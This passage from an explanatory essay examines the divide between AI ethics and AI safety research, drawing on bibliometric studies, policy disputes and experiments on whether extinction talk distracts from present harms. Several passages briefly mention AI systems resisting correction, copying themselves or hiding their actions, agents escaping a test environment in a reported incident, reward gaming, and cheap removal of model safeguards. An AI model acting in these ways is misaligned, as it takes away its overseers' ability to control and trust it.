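| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Rejects the other field's view of the problem |
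| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Sets the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing its arguments |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 3,370 | Discusses its own subject only |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers with a readable full text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper on training image classifiers with mislabelled photographs would get the lowest score on both scales, though its authors had no reason to discuss discrimination law. Most papers in most fields would score just as low for engagement with neighbouring fields.

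The count of references is more informative because it at least identifies papers whose authors had the other field in mind. A quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field. Most of these do so only in passing and still count as disengaged.

Among the few papers that engage seriously, bridging is nearly twice as common as confrontation, but the two fields differ sharply. Ethics researchers produced 26 confrontational papers (1.48% of ethics papers) and 21 bridging ones, while safety researchers produced 6 confrontational papers (0.34% of safety papers) and 38 bridging ones. In one of the confrontational ethics papers, Deborah Raji and her co-authors argue that fears of losing control of AI assume it works better than many deployed systems do. The difference between the fields agrees with Häggström's impression that the demands for silence come mostly from the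 ethics side.

The numbers are small, and part of the difference may come from where people publish. Ethics conferences accept essays that criticise another research programme. A safety researcher who thinks ethics work is trivial is more likely to say so in a blog post, which the study would leave out. Low confrontation is also not the same as respect, since a field can dismiss its critics by never answering them.

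Some of the classification's numbers are more trustworthy than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the rare modes. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons for each score that differed from theirs, and changed their own score if they found the reasons convincing. That raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the increase partly reflects how persuasive the model's reasons were.

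The split between 59 bridging papers and 32 confrontational ones is uncertain because it depends on the integration score, where agreement was worst. The 95.4% disengagement figure is much more reliable. If one in twenty of the papers the model classified as disengaged were actually engaged, the number of engaged papers would rise by about 170, to twice what the study found, but disengagement would still be roughly 91%.

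A further analysis suggests that even the engaged papers seldom disagree about particular risks. Another language model recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers in the three rare modes. In 71% of cases the paper accepted the risk as serious or supported the remedy, and in 26% it did so with conditions. The paper was outright opposed in only 1.4% of cases, or about 17. That is suspiciously few for a set that includes 32 confrontational papers, and the model may have missed some outright opposition. Nobody compared this round of coding with independent human judgements.

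### Shared and separate problems

The fields ignore each other while working on many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose, and found a good deal of overlap. The questions within each shared problem tend to differ:

| Problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a rejected applicant get an explanation she can act on? | Can engineers read a model's inner workings well enough to monitor and control it? |
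| Benchmarks | Does the test measure whether outcomes are fair? | Does the test reveal unreliable behaviour or dangerous abilities? |
| Governance | Who is accountable when a system does harm? | How can a system be kept reliable from design to retirement? |
| Value learning | Whose values should a system learn, and who gets consulted? | How can a system infer what people want and then act on it? |
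| Training data | Where did the data come from, and did people consent? | What will the model memorise, and will it cope with new situations? |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, environmental damage and a person's chance to contest an automated decision get much attention only in ethics papers. Involving the people affected by a system in its design also comes up almost only in ethics papers. Outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signal, systems that improve themselves and collusion between AI systems come up almost only in safety papers. The boundary is blurry even in the study itself, which lists machine unlearning (making a model forget particular training data) both among the methods exclusive to safety and among those the fields share.

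Direct contact between the fields is mostly about values. Roughly 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might, for example, use a safety technique for training models on human preferences to examine whose preferences should count. The confrontational papers express doubt that anybody can combine conflicting values into a single target. No paper in either group addresses making models robust to attack, the subject of 20% of the disengaged papers. Engineers in the two fields mostly don't use each other's tools, although they could do so without settling any moral question.

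The two fields show signs of converging. Their titles and abstracts have grown more alike over the years, mainly because the language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers. But researchers increasingly write with the help of AI, which may be making all papers sound alike.

How separate the fields look also depends on what counts as safety research. In an earlier survey, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed safety papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors or oddities in data that make a system fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. They conclude that most published safety work addresses practical faults in current systems, and that presenting the whole field as a campaign against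 extinction drives away people who could contribute.

This finding is a useful corrective to the stereotype, but it results partly from the search method. The search covered academic databases up to November 2023 and combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". It therefore included work by statisticians who study robust classification and may never have heard of the alignment problem. It also missed web forums, where much of the thinking about catastrophe appears. The 383 papers later made up about a fifth of the safety half of the 2026 study and probably raised its count of disengaged papers.

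The separation between the two fields depends partly on who calls their work AI safety. A broad enough definition would remove the divide. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the idea that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An audit of a biased hiring tool would then be safety research. They find the idea simple and appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

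### Away from the conferences

Neither bibliometric study includes the open letters and angry posts of 2023. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings, and the 2026 study added papers from laboratories but no forum discussions. Peer reviewers also tend to remove insults. Both studies therefore probably understate the hostility, and they also understate the amount of safety research.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why so much safety research appears outside the usual venues. Even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which feels very slow to people who expect human-level AI within a few years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Other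 answers were that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers or were too busy.

This shuts out others besides ethics researchers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety field skip the mainstream conferences and then reinvent existing methods. Much of the distance between safety and ethics may reflect safety's distance from universities in general. Transformer has no obvious motive to exaggerate this, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a large part of the safety field.

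*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what it knows. It examines how members build that community through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to think about the ethics of technology. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, gets a job building language models, and spends her evenings on papers that other members have posted to the forums. She could do all of this without meeting anyone from FAccT, even if she felt no hostility towards them.

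A community like this relies on trust and reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on the study, warns of a monoculture and recommends that safety researchers publish enough of their evidence for outsiders to challenge it. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only the safety side. Hardly anyone has done comparable work on the culture of AI ethics, so it is unclear whether that field is just as closed.

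Researchers' own accounts suggest that the fields differ over evidence more than they dislike each other. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from across safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research on human participants, such as interviews and experiments with users. People from every discipline considered this research valuable, but technical researchers rated it lower than the others did and collaborated across disciplines less often. Several technical interviewees criticised their own colleagues for reducing complicated harms to a single score. The most common obstacles were time, money and access to participants. Most of the sample came from a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so it probably includes few people who refuse to speak to the other side.

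On this evidence, the two research fields mainly ignore each other. The exceptions are a few dozen hostile papers and a public quarrel whose size nobody has measured. The quarrel can be damaging because a reporter or senator is much more likely to come across a famous researcher's attack on the other camp than to come across any of the roughly 3,370 papers that mention the other camp only in passing or not at all.

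## Is the disagreement really about the present versus the future?

By 2026, many safety researchers expected the catastrophe they feared within a few years, while the biased hiring and policing that concern ethics researchers will probably go on for decades. Reporters usually describe ethics researchers as worried about the near term and safety researchers as worried about the long term, which is close to backwards. Bristow and colleagues add that the labels can offend, because "near-term" makes ethics researchers sound short-sighted and "long-term" makes safety researchers sound wise.

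In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to distinguish four different things: how capable the AI system is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Even careful writers switched between these meanings. In a 2019 article meant to bring the two communities together, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh described near-term challenges as immediate and fairly clear, and longer-term ones as less certain, which mixes timing with certainty. The policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

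These examples show how easily the four come apart:

| Problem | AI system | When harm occurs | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Current | Now | Well documented | Serious for the people it rejects |
| Surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power | Current | Now, and perhaps for generations | Documented in part | Possibly permanent for a whole country |
| AI-driven attack on a power grid | Current or slightly better | Perhaps soon | Smaller attacks and tests | Possibly thousands of deaths |
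| AI system that nobody can control | Much more capable | Disputed | Theory, laboratory tests and minor incidents | Possibly extinction |

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought problems like the surveillance example got too little attention because lasting effects of current systems fit neither label. The labels also led people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to show that most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that Bostrom's fears were misplaced. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether working on the problem now was important and could achieve anything.

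### Grounded and speculative risks

In 2023 an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the safety camp argued that separating grounded or certain risks from speculative or ambiguous ones would be more accurate than separating present risks from future ones. Critics dismiss extinction because they think the danger is unreal, or that nobody can know whether it is real, not because it lies in the future. Safety researchers would worry more if they learned that the danger was only a year away.

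This is a better description than the usual one. Prunkl and Whittlestone also suspected that the divide came mainly from a tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones. They quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He complained that nobody could do useful work on a problem so far removed from experience.

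But what counts as speculative changes as evidence comes in. Before July 2026, something like the Hugging Face incident was speculative to most people. After OpenAI's disclosure, it was documented, though extinction was still speculative. Ethics researchers also have speculative worries, such as the slow erosion of democracy.

The fields also rely on different kinds of evidence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers, and found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a test. Ethics papers drew more often on audits, systems in use and research with people. An ethics researcher may see a test score as a poor substitute for finding out whether anyone was hurt. A safety researcher can answer that nobody will be able to collect that kind of evidence about extinction, so the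 field has to study smaller failures and reason from them.

### How unlikely does a catastrophe have to be?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the amount of evidence needed depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A hospital admits many people whose chest pains turn out to be harmless, because sending home someone with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price (2024) takes these examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas in *Big bang, low bar*. He uses them to support the case he and Connelly had made against the *Nature* editors, that anyone who dismisses a possible catastrophe must show it is unlikely enough to ignore.

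Price uses air travel to estimate roughly the highest risk of extinction that people could accept from AI. Airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one for every 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as the limit. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is equivalent, on average, to 800 deaths, so the limit is not absurdly strict. It is unclear whether the AI equivalent of a flight would be a training run, a year of development or the whole technology. Price's case against the editors does not depend on the answer, because they would need extraordinary confidence to rule out the danger under any of these readings.

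One objection is that nobody knows the probability that AI will cause extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, and engineers can often use well-tested physics to calculate when a bridge will fail, but there are no comparable records or theory for extinction caused by AI. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence.

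Price replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either, and NASA's managers had aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when some NASA engineers thought the true rate was about 1 in 100. Officials have to use rough estimates because they are making a choice even if they do nothing.

This is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it is not enough to choose a policy. Suppose a government considers a strict licensing law for frontier models. The law might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also leave a few companies with too much power or delay the discovery of a vaccine, and the probabilities of those outcomes are uncertain too. The law could do more harm than good if the chance of extinction is 0.01%, and could be far too weak if the chance is 20%.

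Price has a weaker answer to an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous disasters matter, anyone could stop any project by inventing a large enough disaster. He replies that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but his critics already dispute the basis for those estimates.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, make a more practical objection. According to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, they argue that any preparation for superintelligence today will prove to have been aimed at the wrong target. They have no such objection to laws on present harms. Their objection is plausible for a law that assumes a particular kind of superintelligence, but much less so for secure test environments or outside testing, which would help with ordinary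 accidents and cyberattacks even if superintelligence never arrived.

### The system or the people who run it

Another disagreement is about where harm comes from. American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and in 2019 researchers showed that it under-referred Black patients. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

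A safety researcher would recognise the problem from the boat race, in which an agent maximised a score that did not measure what its designers thought it did, and would propose a better target. An ethics researcher would ask why the health system spent less on Black patients, why managers accepted cost as a measure of need, and why outsiders had to discover the problem. Both explanations are correct here, but a hospital that only changed the target would still spend too little on some patients.

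The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued generally for the second approach in the journal *Science* in 2023. According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and asked for more work on "sociotechnical" safety, which treats an AI system as one part of a larger system of people and institutions. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) applies this idea to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they like. A rater may prefer a confident answer without knowing that it would later mislead someone. One improvement is to show raters the simulated consequences before they score an answer, but the article also calls for changes to the organisations that use the model.

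The safety side's best answer is that institutions can only manage systems that remain under human control. If a regulator orders a company to withdraw a hiring tool, the company can switch it off. Such an order would achieve little against a system that had copied itself to other computers or could conceal what it was doing.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they point out that organisations making consequential predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Concern about safety is a major reason these organisations have been slow to adopt newer ones. But slow adoption by courts and insurers could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents came from a developer's own test environment. An ethics researcher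 could fairly add that the developer was also an institution and had failed to secure its tests.

### Who decides what "safety" means?

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would require extra safeguards before a company continues developing or releasing a model. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of them would not require a company to act if its model systematically put Black users at a disadvantage in housing or employment. At least two do address discrimination. Nvidia's framework covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

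Silva and Oduro object that companies wrote these rules without consulting the public, and so decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, extend the objection to poorer countries. They argue that what people regard as the worst case depends on their culture. The worst case they consider more realistic is that rich countries and companies write the rules for AI, and people in Africa and elsewhere have to live under ideas of harm they had no part in forming. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, participants at a workshop that Lazar helped to organise also found that work on AI safety mostly left out community groups.

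A defender of the narrower definition could say that some questions need specialists. Biologists do not need a public consultation to find out whether a model helps people make smallpox, and extinction would be about as bad in one culture as in another. But expertise in machine learning does not give anyone the right to decide for other people how much risk to accept, and in return for what. A company that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe imposes it on billions of people who may gain little from the product.

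Silva and Oduro also found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and that none made it central. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they assigned each paper to a single field and defined research on discrimination as ethics. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore almost never have counted as safety. Their evidence about the companies' frameworks does not have this problem.

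Critics disagree about whether to broaden the word "safety" or give it up. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Many people who worried about present harms applauded. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was more wary because the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

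### The moral outlook behind the money

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the safety field's priorities and to the ideas behind much of the field. In a 2024 paper, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists go further and hope that posthuman minds will spread through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence, and rationalists try to improve human reasoning. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

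In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that early eugenicists tried to improve the population by influencing who had children. Some of them also developed transhumanism, the hope of going beyond humanity, which later became associated with genetic engineering and AI. Gebru and Torres argue that people from these movements made artificial general intelligence an industry-wide goal and brought discriminatory attitudes with them. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Gebru also complained to Truthdig's audience that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, and that the movement was in effect stopping her from doing her job.

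In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find strange. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Treating them as one movement is a bit like treating Republicans and Democrats as one party because both believe in elections. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Rejecting an idea as false because it came from eugenics would also be another case of the genetic fallacy.

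Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Anyone who believes AI could kill everybody within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their views on people in the distant future. Whether this is true of support for a particular project depends on how much the project would reduce the risk. One that reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, so nobody needs longtermism to support it. One that reduced the chance by only one in a million would save an average of 8,000, and many health programmes could do better for the same money. But a longtermist who also counts 100 trillion possible future people would add 100 million lives to that average, making the project better than almost anything else.

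So the moral outlook makes a big difference only to people who think the danger is tiny. Gebru recalls someone telling her more than ten years ago that even a minuscule chance of extinction made AI the most important problem in the world. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers mostly treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that few people have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion risk.

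Values can also divide people who agree on the facts. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the view that society should help the worst-off first. Someone who holds this view could believe the risk of extinction is real and still choose to work on discrimination. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. This is true, but if the chance of extinction is 5%, there is a 95% chance that people will have to live with the surveillance.

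One part of the critique does not depend on eugenics or longtermism. Engineers can test a system built for a specific use. But in an abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety. Many safety researchers have nearly the same worry. Yudkowsky wants to stop development because nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and Torres also supports a moratorium.

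### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) tries to join the two sets of concerns. It distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

Her main example is set in 2040. In outline, it goes like this:

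1. Convincing fakes become so common that people stop trusting the news, official records and even messages from friends.
2. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading makes financial markets less stable.
3. Criminals take over household devices connected to the internet and use them in larger and larger cyberattacks.
4. An AI-driven attack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow.
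5. Distrust and disinformation prevent governments from restoring order or working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The weakening in the first three steps matters more than the attack itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack like this has a 10% chance of happening. If a healthy society would fail to recover from one in 10,000 such attacks, the risk of permanent collapse is one in 100,000. If distrust and unemployment raise that failure rate to one in 100, the risk becomes one in 1,000. The earlier harms make an existential catastrophe a hundred times more likely, even if none of them could cause one alone.

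Safety researchers can object that societies have collapsed many times without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic shows only that a shock can spread around the world. The world recovered from it, and Kasirzadeh needs to explain why it would not recover from the shock in her scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a problem for a scenario of economic collapse, because a collapsing economy would struggle to build chips and data centres.

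They can also object that slow catastrophes are not new to their field. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles. It points out that Bostrom included a slow erosion of human values among existential risks in 2002. Kasirzadeh is still right that sudden catastrophes have dominated the discussion.

Ethics researchers object instead that if discrimination matters because it might help to destroy civilisation, a rejected job applicant matters only as a small contribution to that risk. She has a claim to fair treatment even if society is stable. The scenario also includes discrimination only as part of the infringement of rights, not as its own category. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction and lists accumulative risks such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, but it does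 not list discrimination among them.

The idea has nevertheless helped people bring neglected subjects into the safety field. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to argue that safety researchers should study jobs and inequality. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to everyday conversations with AI. Each reply to a distressed user might be sympathetic and within the rules, yet months of such replies could gradually worsen the user's distress. Testing replies one at a time would miss this harm.

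### Open weights and independent audits

These disagreements affect what the camps ask governments to do. Bristow and colleagues list the danger of openly released models among the fundamental questions in dispute. Anyone who has such a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and modify it on their own computers.

Many ethics researchers favour open release because it weakens the largest companies' control over AI. A researcher who wants to know whether a model treats African American dialect as a sign of low intelligence can examine the model without asking its developer. Developers in poorer countries can adapt the model to languages that the company ignored. Safety researchers worry that a company cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. If the model turns out a year later to be good at designing pathogens, the company can block dangerous requests on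 its own website but cannot change the copies that others have downloaded. Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. In 2023 researchers stripped most of them from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

Neither camp is united on open release. Some ethics researchers oppose releasing image models that people use to make sexual deepfakes, and many safety researchers depend on open models for their experiments. Tests before release could settle the easy cases, but for the most capable models the dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Price's principle would require the developer to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A defender of openness would ask critics to show that the model adds much to what people can already do with a search engine or an older model.

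The two camps disagree far less about independent audits, because neither trusts companies to judge their own products. The pause letter called for audits, and ethics researchers had been doing them for years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but the worst one was wrong about darker-skinned women more than a third of the time.

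The camps would still want different audits. A safety auditor mainly wants to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, while an ethics auditor wants records of how it affected people afterwards. One law could require both audits, since both kinds of auditor need access to the system, independence from the company and the right to publish bad results. Neither could certify that a general-purpose system is safe in every use, but either could show when a company's claims about it are false.

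## Does talk of extinction take attention away from present harms?

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Many others made similar arguments that year, including Deborah Raji, Meredith Whittaker and Meta's Nick Clegg. Safety advocates replied that there was room for both concerns. Hardly anyone on either side checked whether attention and resources were in fact shifting, although they could have counted things such as articles, grants and hearings.

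People and institutions have limited attention, so time they spend on extinction is not available for present harms. But a senator who reads about extinction might otherwise have read about farm subsidies, not biased hiring software. An alarming story about AI could also make her curious about its other dangers.

Häggström's example of the newspapers showed that stories on present harms can become more common while making up a smaller share of the coverage. The effect on readers depends on how much they read. Suppose newspapers print 200 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 180 of them on present harms. After a scare they print 400, with 240 on present harms and 160 on extinction. There are 60 more articles on present harms, but their share has dropped from 90% to 60%. Somebody who reads ten of these articles a month, chosen at random, would on average have read nine on present harms before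 the scare and six after it. If the scare leads her to read twenty, she reads twelve on present harms. A Senate subcommittee has less room to add hearings. If it can hold only ten a year on AI and picks its subjects in proportion to the news, the number on present harms falls from nine to six.

The number of articles about present harms is the right figure for testing a claim that reporters have stopped investigating biased software. The share of articles about those harms matters more for a claim about officials, whose time is fixed. Neither figure shows whether victims are worse off, since one good investigation can help them more than many opinion columns.

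### Does attention run out?

Communication scholars were arguing about whether one issue draws attention away from another long before ChatGPT. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, described the public agenda as a zero-sum game, in which one issue can rise only if another falls. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes, excluding advertisements, and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

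He tested the idea on three issues between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. For each week, he compared the number of stories about each issue on the front page of the New York Times and the evening network news with the percentage of Americans who called it the country's most important problem. As he had predicted, news about either the war or the deficit drew people's concern away from the other. But news about the war and the deficit made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about what both would do to the economy.

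Zhu concluded that competition was the general rule because four of the six relationships he tested pointed that way, but two of those four were not statistically significant. His measure also builds in some competition, because a person who names the war as the most important problem usually doesn't also name the deficit. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used Gallup's version of the same question from 1958 to 2020 and again found that issues mostly compete. Exceptions were more common among issues of values and quality of life than among issues of money and security.

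So it matters whether biased software and extinction are related like the war and the deficit, or like the war and the recession. Both are about AI, and often the same reporters cover them, so the second comparison is more plausible. Environmental news is an even closer comparison. On Sweden's main public television news between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one environmental problem went with more coverage of the others. This shows that related problems can share the news for decades without crowding each other out, though it does not prove that one story caused the next, since a general rise in environmental feeling could have increased coverage of all of them at once.

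Psychologists have a related idea, the finite pool of worry, which holds that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. The pandemic let researchers test this because it was a huge and sudden new worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked people's attention to various threats and their worry about them in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A panel survey of 1,858 people in Britain likewise found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate. On Twitter, however, people posted less about the climate when COVID cases and deaths were high.

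This distinction is useful in the dispute over AI because somebody can be as worried as ever about discrimination and still go a month without reading or doing anything about it. Researchers have studied worry best, but a test of the distraction hypothesis also needs evidence about what people read and do.

### Three experiments with headlines

The main experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a paper by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and registered their predictions in advance.

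One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups. In the first experiment, participants then rated only whether AI could cause each of several kinds of outcome. The researchers realised that people might be mixing up likelihood and impact when they answered, so in the second experiment they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the last experiment.

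The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. An adjusted p-value near zero means that chance is a poor explanation for a difference, even after adjusting for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Below 0.01 |
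| AI can cause existential catastrophe | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms are likely | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms are likely | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
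| Immediate harms would have a large impact | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause it. It did not weaken their belief that AI could cause immediate harms, and may have strengthened it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. The third experiment's p-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect could still exist. The unweighted average of the two experiments is a fall of roughly 0.15 points out of ten, which would not matter much even if it were real.

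The impact question may also be a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential catastrophe about the same as the impact of immediate harms, which is odd if they took the question literally. Perhaps they gave a high score to anything that sounded very bad.

The article's title is stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants gave their opinions after reading five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for three years. They were also volunteers on a survey website with nothing else competing for their time. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments measured the effect of adding stories about extinction to someone's reading,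 whereas critics mainly worry that editors will drop stories on present harms, such as biased hiring, to make room for them.

Still, the experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about present harms. They also changed the terms of the debate. When the article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology, said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the evidence was against both.

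### What people worry about

If worry about extinction displaced other worries, the effect should have begun to appear by the autumn of 2026, after the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. CBS interviewed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September, about a week after he resigned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Concern about jobs was as widespread as in earlier polls.

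About eight in ten Americans said in an October AP-NORC poll that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. One of them, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and also mentioned *The Terminator*.

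An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the same month put several dangers to the same people, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* recounts:

| Danger from the growth of AI | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
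| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

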